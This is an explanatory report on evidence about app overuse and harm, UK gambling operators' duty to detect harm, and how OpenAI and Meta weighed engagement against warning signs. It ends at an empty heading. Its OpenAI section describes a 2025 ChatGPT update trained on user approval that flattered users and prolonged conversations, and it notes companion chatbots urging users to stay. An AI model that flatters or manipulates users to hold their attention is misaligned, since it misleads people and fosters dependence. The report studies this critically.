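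To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so current use depends partly on past use.

To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits for each app, which would take effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that some had trouble stopping on their own.

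Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The model doesn't count habit alone as a problem, since people also form habits they are glad to have. The 31% is about twice the reduction that the limits produced, so much of it depends on the model. Another limitation is that the participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements early in the pandemic, although the estimate rises when the researchers weight the sample to resemble the national population.

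People also varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Total time isn't enough to tell these groups apart, because someone who spends two hours a day on these apps may want to spend that long or may regret most of it.

A limit that someone sets and then breaks would be a more direct sign of lost control. In the experiment, some participants could override a limit immediately, while others had to wait up to 20 minutes or could not override it. A company that lets people override their own limits could count how often each person does so. The count would miss anyone who doesn't recognize a problem, and participants consistently underestimated their future use. It would also depend on people finding the tool, and Allcott and colleagues note that platforms tend to bury such tools in settings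 menus, where few people use them.

Limits could also help a company judge a new feature. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which people would want to use more in the future, from addictive ones, which they would choose in advance to do without. Both kinds increase time spent, but if a company ran an A/B test and offered limits to users with and without the feature, an addictive feature should lead more people to set them, while an engaging one should not.

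### When people leave Facebook and Instagram

Overuse by this definition does not necessarily make people unhappy. Participants paid to cut back reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not detectably change.

A much larger experiment tested the effect of stopping altogether (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*). Before the 2020 US election, the team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off it for six weeks and the rest for one week. Independent academics ran the study with researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms and could not block publication.

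People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. For comparison, psychological treatments improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

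People who had used the platform more did not benefit detectably more from leaving. The AI deactivation experiment had a similar result, but it relied on people's own estimates of their time, whereas Meta had exact records. Even with those records, the Facebook test was not very sensitive. The average effect had a margin of error of about 0.03, so a comparison of heavier and lighter users would have a margin of about 0.06. The heavier half could have gained 0.08 and the lighter half 0.04, and the difference would still have been within that margin.

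Age and gender may matter more than hours of use. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the finding needs another test.

Logs from participants' phones also showed that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram did not detectably reduce their total app use. So the experiment mostly compared social media with other apps rather than with time offline.

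Recent evidence on taking a break is mixed. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review that found no average effect of giving up social media. But *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a study in which young adults had less depression, anxiety and insomnia after a week off, especially those who had reported problematic use. If that pattern is real, asking people about their problems would be a better way to identify who benefits from a break than counting their hours. However, people who score badly on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next even without a break, and comparing the same people before and after can't rule out this explanation.

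All this makes correlations from logs look less reliable as a guide to harm. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the methods that most earlier studies used, comparing heavier with lighter users and following individuals over time. The errors were unpredictable, and the estimated effect sometimes had the wrong sign. A company with perfect records of use could still be wrong about whether its product helps or harms people.

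### What platforms gain by optimizing for engagement

These studies compared people who used a product more with people who used it less. Others have examined what happens when a platform tries to increase engagement through what it shows or sends people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed, then asked the users about both sets.

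The algorithm favored emotional tweets and tweets hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but people might have seen fewer views that differed from their own. The audit shows that engagement and stated preference can differ for a single tweet, and the researchers had to ask users to detect the difference. Because the audit studied tweets rather than people's lives, it doesn't show that the ranking made anyone dependent.

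In Facebook's notification experiment, people who were sent only a few notifications became more satisfied but at first used Facebook less. *Notifications* (2023), by the company's data analysts, reports that their use then gradually rose, and after a year they were using Facebook more than people who received the usual number. A company that ended the test after a few weeks would have seen the drop in use and gone back to sending more notifications.

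This result is some of the best evidence that patient companies can serve both growth and users. But the analysts published it as a success story, and their short account doesn't give the size of the effects. Higher use after a year also doesn't prove that users benefited, because people form habits in that time. The evidence of benefit comes from users' satisfaction, which the company measured separately.

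Instagram also reduced notifications by replacing a model that predicted who would click with one that estimated how much a notification would change someone's behavior (Meta, 2022). The company could then stop notifying people who would have opened the app anyway, and engagement did not fall. However, a system like this concentrates notifications on the people they affect most. On Facebook, problematic users responded to a larger share of their notifications, so the total number sent could fall while the people least able to resist them received as many as before. To check for this, a company would have to compare users' notification counts with their answers to a survey about control over their use.

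### What may not carry over to chatbots

We can probably learn even less from a chatbot user's total time than from a Facebook user's. People use chatbots for work as well as company, and a programmer who spends six hours a day with one may be doing what an employer asked. Some Facebook signals also don't apply to chatbots. A burst of messages to friends may suggest that someone is upset, but people send messages to a chatbot whatever they use it for.

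Chatbot companies may be able to detect dependence better than Facebook's researchers could, because they have the full text of conversations. To protect privacy, Facebook's researchers counted messages without reading them, and could learn about a breakup only by asking. A chatbot user may describe the breakup, the lost sleep and the failed attempts to stop in the chat itself. The weak separation that Cheng and colleagues found is therefore a reason for caution about logs of time and visits, but a system that reads conversations might detect more.

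People may report their chatbot use more accurately than their phone or social media use, which made up nearly all the comparisons of self-reported and logged use that Parry and colleagues collected. People often check their phones or social media for a few seconds without remembering it. They might more easily recall sitting down to ask a chatbot for advice.

Continued use also means something different on a social network, where a person who leaves may lose touch with friends. Allcott and colleagues note that people may stay on a platform they would prefer not to exist, because they would miss out if they left while others stayed. Chatbot users can usually leave without losing human contact, so their return may be stronger evidence that the product itself draws them back. Leaving could still be hard for someone whose chatbot remembers years of conversations.

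The small average effects of social media and games are weak reassurance about chatbots. When people left Instagram, they mostly moved to other apps, whereas someone who stops asking a chatbot for advice may turn to a friend. A feed has to choose from what other people have posted, while a chatbot can write a new reply for each user. A company that trains a chatbot to hold attention can therefore fit it to one person's weaknesses more closely than a feed could be, and the average effects of Facebook in 2020 would not measure how much harm that does.

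## Gambling companies that must watch their own data for harm

Online gambling companies also tailor offers to individual customers, and they usually earn more when a customer loses more. British rules still require them to search their customer records for signs of harm. Gambling is therefore a rare test of whether companies act on warning signs about their most profitable customers.

### What British operators must do

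To keep their licences, online operators must follow the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, which requires them to monitor customers from the moment an account opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The examples in the table come from the Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), updated in August 2023.

| Required indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | Spending a lot compared with other customers |
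| Patterns of spend | Binges, or large deposits on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Lengthening sessions, play overnight |
| Gambling behavior | Chasing losses, betting heavily after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, or requests for a bonus after losing |
| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs, limits too high to mean anything |
| Account indicators | Failed deposits, regularly leaving winnings in the account |

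Operators must match their response to the number and strength of the indicators. They might start with a pop-up message about deposit limits, then phone the customer, require a spending limit, impose a time-out and finally close the account. In serious cases they must skip the gentler steps.

When a customer shows "strong indicators of harm", the operator must stop direct marketing and block new bonuses. It must also respond automatically, for example by blocking deposits until staff review the case. The customer can contest the decision.

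The marketing ban has a large gap because each operator decides which indicators count as strong. An operator that sets a high threshold can keep sending bonuses to more of its customers. The ban also does not cover non-monetary rewards, though the guidance asks operators to consider withholding them.

Another rule requires operators to contact a minimum share of their customers about their gambling, at least equal to the official rate of problem gambling for the games they offer. An operator can meet this quota without contacting the right people. If 1,000 of its customers are problem gamblers and it contacts 1,000 customers, of whom 300 are problem gamblers, it meets the quota but misses the other 700. Pop-up messages count as contacts, and the rule doesn't specify what a contact must achieve.

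### From deposits to a risk score

Gamblers chase losses when they keep betting, or bet more, to win back what they have lost. Logs don't record that intention, so researchers look for patterns that suggest it. Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, counted how often players made three deposits in less than 12 hours, or a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, also measured how often players ended a session with less than €5 in their account. Another sign is a cancelled withdrawal, when a player asks to take out winnings but then leaves the money available for betting.

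The time of each bet shows when someone gambles at night, but session length is harder to determine. Auer and Griffiths treated bets within 15 minutes of each other as one session. The organizations that supplied Perrot and colleagues' data left out session length because calculating it took too much computing.

The simplest way to combine these signs is to add up points. Auer and Griffiths describe a system that grew out of meetings between five large operators. It has nine markers, including failed deposits and late-night gambling. Some are based on the customer's own past, such as whether yesterday's deposit was 2.5 times their six-month average. Others use a fixed limit, such as 20 deposits in 28 days. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and the total determines the response.

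| Total score | Response |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | None |
| 8–9 | Level 1 |
| 10–14 | Level 2 |
| 15–27 | Level 3 |

A customer with top scores on two markers and zero on the rest has 6 points, which triggers no intervention. Reaching Level 3 requires points on at least five markers, so an operator that counted only Level 3 as a strong indicator of harm could keep sending bonuses to someone with top scores on four markers. When researchers applied the system to betting records, fewer than 1% of players qualified for any intervention on an average day. High scores were also strongly associated with being among the heaviest bettors, so the system may partly measure heavy use.

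Machine learning sets the weights from data instead. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated probability that a player has a problem is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

where each *x* is a measurement, such as deposits per session. The computer chooses *a* and the weights *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on to fit a group of players whose status researchers already know. Much therefore depends on how the researchers decided who had a problem.

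### Self-exclusion or a questionnaire

Many models are trained on records of self-exclusion, in which players ask a site to lock them out for a set period. Operators already hold these records for every customer. *Using machine learning to predict gambling problems on the BC PlayNow platform* (Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, 2020) describes one such model, which used a year of online casino records. According to Auer and Griffiths, the researchers compared 2,157 players who had excluded themselves with 17,526 who had not. The best predictor was variation in how much a player bet per session.

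But self-exclusion is a poor measure of problem gambling. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of 7,732 self-excluded players. Half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had opened their account within the previous week, so the site had little record of their gambling.

Self-exclusion may also capture only a small portion of the people experiencing harm, according to *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Murch, French and Kairouz, 2025). A model trained on self-exclusion records will tend to find people who act on their own behalf and may overlook those who most need someone else to notice. Operators can influence the result too. If an operator hid its self-exclusion button, fewer players would use it, and a model trained on the new records would find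 fewer people at risk even though nobody's gambling had changed.

Better studies survey the players, usually with the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Its nine questions cover the past year and include whether the player has borrowed money to gamble or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen problem gambler above a randomly chosen other player. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

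The table compares the studies by Perrot and colleagues and by Auer and Griffiths with a Quebec study that Auer and Griffiths summarize and with *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, by Heirene, Zhang and colleagues. The AUC for the European casino players comes from *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*.

| Players | Number analysed | AUC | Main reason for caution |
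|---|---|---|---|
| French poker players, horse-race and sports bettors | 7,359 | 0.72–0.82 | Only 1.1% of those invited answered |
| French lottery and scratch-card players | 5,079 | 0.63–0.76 | Few problem gamblers |
| Quebec online gamblers | 9,145 | 0.84 | Many barely active players, who are easy to classify |
| European casino players | 1,287 | 0.73 | Players sought out the questionnaire themselves |
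| Australian sports and race bettors | 1,470 | 0.75 | At least half of flags were wrong |
| North American gamblers, excluding lottery-only players | 963 | 0.79 | Very small test group |

These models do better than total time on Facebook, where the measure would rank a problematic user above another user about 58% of the time. But an AUC can make a model sound more useful than it is. In their 2026 study, Auer and Griffiths tested their models on a fifth of the players. Their published percentages imply a test group of about 193 people, including 29 problem gamblers. The model with the highest AUC flagged about 65 people, of whom about 15 were problem gamblers, compared with about ten if 65 people had been picked at random. Another model caught only 3% of the problem gamblers but was 83% accurate, slightly below the roughly 85% accuracy of flagging nobody.

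Heirene and colleagues had better results. Their models found 65–76% of high-risk customers, and 33–50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk. Adding two survey questions, about satisfaction with gambling and the number of betting accounts held, raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85. Most of the gain came from the satisfaction question. Using six months of records instead of 30 days made little difference.

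Murch and colleagues studied how accurate a detector must be to be acceptable by asking 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge charts of hypothetical detectors. Their answers implied that a detector should find at least 74% of people with problems and correctly clear at least 69% of the others. Some of the Australian models may meet that standard, but the charts deliberately left out how common problem gambling is. If 3% of customers had a problem, a detector that only just met the standard would be wrong about roughly 93% of the people it flagged. The gamblers might have set a higher standard had they known this.

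The French models did badly on the milder cases, which matter most for early warning. The poker and betting model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people without problems, but only 12% of those at moderate risk. The lottery model classified none of the moderate-risk players correctly. The models may have put some of these players in the highest category, which would still bring them to an operator's attention.

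The questionnaire studies also don't show that a model can spot problems in advance. They compare recent betting with problems over the same weeks or the past year, so the problems may have come first. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* cites research in which behavior during the first seven days predicted later high-risk gambling. That is closer to an early warning, but the research used only account data, so it doesn't show whether the players later reported harm.

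Industry ties are common in this research. Auer works for Neccton, which sells player-tracking software, and a grant funded by the casino company Bally's paid for part of Heirene and colleagues' study. Researchers in several countries found similar results, so these ties are unlikely to explain everything.

### What happened after warnings and limits

Finding people at risk is useful only if the operator can then help them. Auer and Griffiths review studies, many of them their own, in which players spent less after setting limits or receiving personal messages about losses, playing at night or chasing losses. In one study, players who had won large amounts received a message encouraging them to withdraw some of the money. About 38% made a withdrawal on the day they read it.

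The 38% is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar players withdrew money anyway. People who choose to set a limit may already have decided to cut down, and after an unusually heavy night of gambling, the next will probably be lighter with or without a warning. Random assignment would deal with both problems, but the withdrawal study used matched controls, players chosen for their similarity to those who got the message.

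Even a randomized trial could mislead if it used only one site's records, because they don't show who has moved to a rival. A chatbot company's records have the same gap. The Gambling Commission nevertheless treats a fall in the indicators after contact as the key measure of success. It says it is good practice to follow up a sample of customers with a problem-gambling questionnaire, which would help fill this gap. A regulator could also combine records across companies, as the French regulator did for Perrot and colleagues.

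Some player protections may pay for themselves. Auer and Griffiths report that players who voluntarily set spending limits were more loyal to the operator. But these players may already have been in control of their gambling, and it is easier for an operator to keep them than to give up the income from someone who has lost control.

### When the best customers are the ones at risk

Some operators run VIP schemes, which reward big spenders with bonuses, gifts and personal account managers. Depositing large sums several times a day could both qualify a customer for such a scheme and trigger a harm alert.

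Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, writes for the Gambling Commission that high spenders are a small proportion of customers but provide "a significant proportion" of gross gambling yield, the money operators keep after paying out winnings. The update doesn't give the percentage. Less than 3% of accounts exceed the spending thresholds the Commission eventually plans to use, which for most adults are net deposits of £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. Hypothetically, if 3% of customers deposited an average of £3,000 over 90 days and everyone else deposited £100, that 3% would supply 48% of all deposits.

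High spenders are two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. That doesn't mean most of them are in financial difficulty, but Rhodes warns that operators may keep sending offers to those who are if they fail to identify them. The Commission therefore plans to make operators check high spenders' credit records, and to forbid any commercial use of the results. Rhodes expects any fall in the industry's income to come mainly from high spenders in financial difficulty, so the regulator accepts that protecting them may cost operators money.

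The Gambling Commission plans to introduce financial risk assessments cautiously. In July 2026, it announced that the largest operators would first assess customers who deposit more than £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for those under 25 (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). It set no start date and promised not to punish operators in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment.

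Past cases suggest that detection is often not the main obstacle. The Gambling Commission describes a customer who told the operator about a recent bereavement and said they were struggling with their gambling. The operator kept offering them bonuses.

Petfre, which runs Betfred's online business, responded too slowly to signs of harm. According to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), after the company flagged a customer for review, it would not flag them again for seven days. When one customer passed a deposit trigger, the company contacted them but decided to take no further action. The customer deposited and lost another £17,900 within the next 24 hours.

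Petfre also went more than two years without clearly defining its strong indicators of harm, and agreed to pay £900,000. An operator can hardly apply the marketing ban reliably if it hasn't decided whom the ban covers, though violating that ban was not among Petfre's breaches.

Staff may also mistake a valuable customer for a safe one. *Rank's Grosvenor Casinos to Pay £5m Over Money Laundering and Safer Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that staff at Grosvenor's physical casinos treated wealth or a winning streak as a reason for lighter checks. The guidance for online operators, by contrast, warns that heavy betting after a big win could hide harm or lead to it.

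Other customers hit limits that should have prompted a stronger response. CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action* describes a Spreadex customer who reached a daily deposit limit several times in a short period, yet the company did not step up its intervention. The Independent reports that Platinum Gaming customers repeatedly breached loss limits and lost thousands within hours or days of registering.

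Published cases can't show how often operators fail, because the regulator publishes only the failures it finds. They also rarely reveal the motive. A seven-day gap between reviews may come from bad software rather than a wish to keep a customer who is losing. The operator keeps the £17,900 either way, so it has less reason to fix bad software quickly.

### What carries over to chatbots

Gambling logs record money lost, which is part of the harm. They don't show whether £500 was someone's rent or a small part of their savings, but credit records can help with that. Chatbot logs record no comparable loss, and no outside agency records neglected friends or missed sleep.

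In Auer and Griffiths' 2026 study, a model based on behavior predicted problem gambling no worse than one that also included amounts of money. This may offer chatbot companies some hope, although the "behavior" included how often people deposited money, which has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot with a monthly fee. The comparison is also doubtful because the researchers report that the model with more variables fitted the data less well. That shouldn't happen if they fitted both models to the same players, since the larger model could give the extra variables a weight of zero.

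The conflict of interest also differs. A casino earns more when a gambler loses more, while a chatbot company that charges a flat fee earns nothing directly from a subscriber's extra hours of use and has to pay for the computing. It still benefits if dependent users never cancel. A chatbot company that sells advertising or charges by the message would have incentives closer to a casino's.

Chatbot companies could adopt a version of the marketing ban by no longer sending reminders and discounts to users who show strong signs of dependence. To be useful, the ban would also have to cover the chatbot's replies, which are the most persuasive part of the product. A casino can withhold a bonus without changing the roulette wheel, but a companion chatbot can use its replies to urge someone to stay, as De Freitas and colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps.

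The validation method carries over best to chatbots. A chatbot company could survey a sample of users about control and harm, test its detector against their answers, and check whether a few survey questions improve detection more than extra months of logs, as they did for the Australian bettors. But the company would have to find its own questions. Satisfaction helped identify high-risk gamblers, whereas Facebook users who reported problems rated their time there as more valuable than other users did.

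## What companies did when growth and harm signals disagreed

British gambling operators have a legal duty to look for harm and act on it, but in the United States OpenAI had no such duty in early 2025, nor did Meta for most of its history. Managers at the two companies decided for themselves what to do when a product seemed both popular and harmful. The evidence about those decisions comes from company statements, employee interviews and court cases, and some of it is still disputed.

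### OpenAI and the flattering update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure.

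| 2025 | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Emails from users about revelatory conversations with ChatGPT | Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders | Altman asked colleagues to look into it |
| March | A study linking heavy use to worse outcomes | Safety researchers | They suggested break reminders, which OpenAI added months later |
| April | Better ratings and more daily returns in an A/B test | Product staff | OpenAI released the new version |
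| April | A sense that the same version was "off" | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone | The release went ahead |
| Late April | Public complaints about flattery | Anyone reading social media | OpenAI withdrew the version within days |
| October | A safer model that "wasn't connecting with users" | Turley | A goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year |

The April version, known internally as HH, was one of several candidates to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI finished releasing HH on April 25. When a user then mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

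OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI calls the decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on whether anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had the correct warning before launch and gave it too little weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, lists who made the final decision among its open questions.

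### Why the A/B test looked good

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favors the flattering reply once *w* exceeds one third. If *w* starts at zero and three changes each add 0.12, training would still favor the honest reply after any one or two of them, but all three would raise *w* to 0.36 and favor the flattering reply.

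The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's sycophancy because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had trained the model to win approval, then treated approval as evidence that the model was better. It also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery can improve those results too. A dedicated sycophancy test would have been a more independent check. OpenAI had none in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

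Oddly, people in the test liked a version that the public ridiculed. Perhaps praise is pleasant in a private conversation and seems absurd only when screenshots show that everyone is getting it. If so, public complaints protect users well from blatant flattery but poorly from anything subtler. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. Altman soon acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Users had been using it for a month without forcing OpenAI to withdraw it.

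OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These promises address the mistake it made in April, but they don't specify who can stop a launch when the product team disagrees. By late July, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

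Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that the next default model, GPT-5, was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not recognize harmful patterns across a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 had improved markedly but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

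### The break reminders that waited

After the study with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the idea aside until reports of severe effects on some users emerged months later.

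The colleagues' objection was reasonable, since the study had not randomly assigned how long people used the chatbot. The evidence for releasing HH came from a stronger design, a randomized test. But that test measured whether people liked the model and came back, and nobody had run a comparable test for harm. OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by showing break reminders to a random group of users and asking them afterwards how they were doing. A reminder takes little work to add and is easy to withdraw, so it needed less evidence than a new default model.

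OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress, the kind of harm the March emails hinted at. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused such crises. Searching conversations also creates work for people, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

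### Growth goals after the rollback

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Four employees described the message to the Times, along with a linked memo that contained the 5% goal.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it also tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are often a sign of this, but in OpenAI's own tests people returned more often to HH, a version whose behavior the company later acknowledged could raise safety concerns.

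OpenAI could reach its goal of 5% more daily users by attracting 5% more people with ordinary habits, which would be little indication of dependence either way. It could also reach the goal if its existing users came on an average of 12.6 days a month instead of 12. That increase might come from a better product or from one that encourages dependence, and the daily total would be the same in either case.

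OpenAI remained under pressure to grow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman put off work on advertising and other projects in December to improve ChatGPT. According to a secondhand account in The Mainstream, he told teams to rely more on one-click user feedback, the kind of signal that had contributed to the April failure. If that is accurate, the risk of a similar failure depends heavily on whether the promised sycophancy tests now carry enough weight to offset that feedback. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had trouble keeping subscribers.

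More documents may emerge, since 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records in June 2026 on subjects including sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond constructively. Eight states sued in October, citing sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California filed its own suit in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims. None of this establishes intent. OpenAI has admitted only that it added a signal that rewarded agreeableness, had no test for the result, and trusted its usage data over its testers.

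### Meta's "meaningful" interactions

In 2018, Meta, then called Facebook, tried to replace a crude engagement measure with a better one. It announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing, and it was willing to accept less use, at least at first. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

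Facebook still had to compute the new measure from clicks. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like was worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30, so four substantial angry comments would earn a post more points than 100 likes. Facebook's data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and toxic material were especially common among reshared posts.

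Zuckerberg had a chance to act on the warning in 2020, when staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. According to an internal memo quoted by the Journal, he was unwilling to apply the change broadly if it meant a material loss in the metric for meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that metric to protect users' well-being, but it became a reason to reject a protection. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades, but its data scientists had made a narrower claim. Because the episode concerns anger and misinformation, it is evidence of how Meta made decisions, not of dependence.

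### What Béjar's surveys asked

Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had led Facebook's work on user safety, returned as a consultant in 2019 and pressed Instagram to survey people about bad experiences. In one large internal survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In October 2021, Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg and other leaders that 51% of Instagram users said they had a bad or harmful experience in a week. He added that only 1% of those people reported it to the company, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. Béjar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that Zuckerberg never answered.

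Meta's public reports gave a very different impression because they counted the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. The company replied that these prevalence figures and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that it acts on both. The measures do differ, and the gap can be large. If 0.05% of views are of content that breaks the rules and a teenager sees 2,000 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both figures would be accurate, but a parent would learn much more from the second. The surveys can also include upsetting messages that break no rule, which prevalence figures exclude by design.

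Béjar's surveys measured harassment and other bad experiences, and someone can have many of those without being dependent on Instagram. The surveys are relevant here because he asked users about harm directly and Meta's leaders had the results.

### A study that plaintiffs say Meta buried

Reuters reported in November 2025 on a court filing from school districts' litigation against Meta and other platforms. The filing describes a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then ended the work and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative", although staff privately told a senior executive that the findings were valid. Meta says it stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

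Meta's objection is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But every deactivation experiment has this weakness, and a company could test for it by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether only those who expected to feel better did. The much larger experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in which Meta took part the same year, also found a benefit from leaving Facebook, though a small one. That result doesn't explain why Meta stopped the Mercury study, which only the documents and witness testimony can establish.

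### Tools that almost nobody used

Testimony in the states' 2026 trial against Meta dealt more directly with overuse. According to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen mental well-being team from 2022 to 2023, testified about a feature that prompted teenagers to take a ten-minute break after extended scrolling. Teenagers had to switch it on themselves, and about one in 600 (0.165%) did. Even if the prompts had cut those teenagers' use by a fifth, average use among all teenagers would have fallen by 0.033%.

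Low adoption doesn't prove that teenagers wanted no help. In the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most adults used time limits when researchers offered them the tool. Volichenko said he discussed the adoption figures with his manager, who told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect the company from coming lawsuits. If this one employee's account of one conversation is accurate, Meta got some of the benefit of having a safety feature whether or not anyone used it.

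The other disputed decision was whether to hide like counts. Meta tested hiding them in 2020, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers, particularly girls. The attorneys general alleged that Meta estimated a 1% loss of advertising revenue and then declined to make hidden counts the default. Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive. Both could be true, because a company can honestly find the evidence for a benefit uncertain and still be swayed by a precise estimate of lost revenue. Such an estimate is available quickly, while the benefit to a few unhappy teenagers may not show up in an average.

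### What the courts decided in 2026

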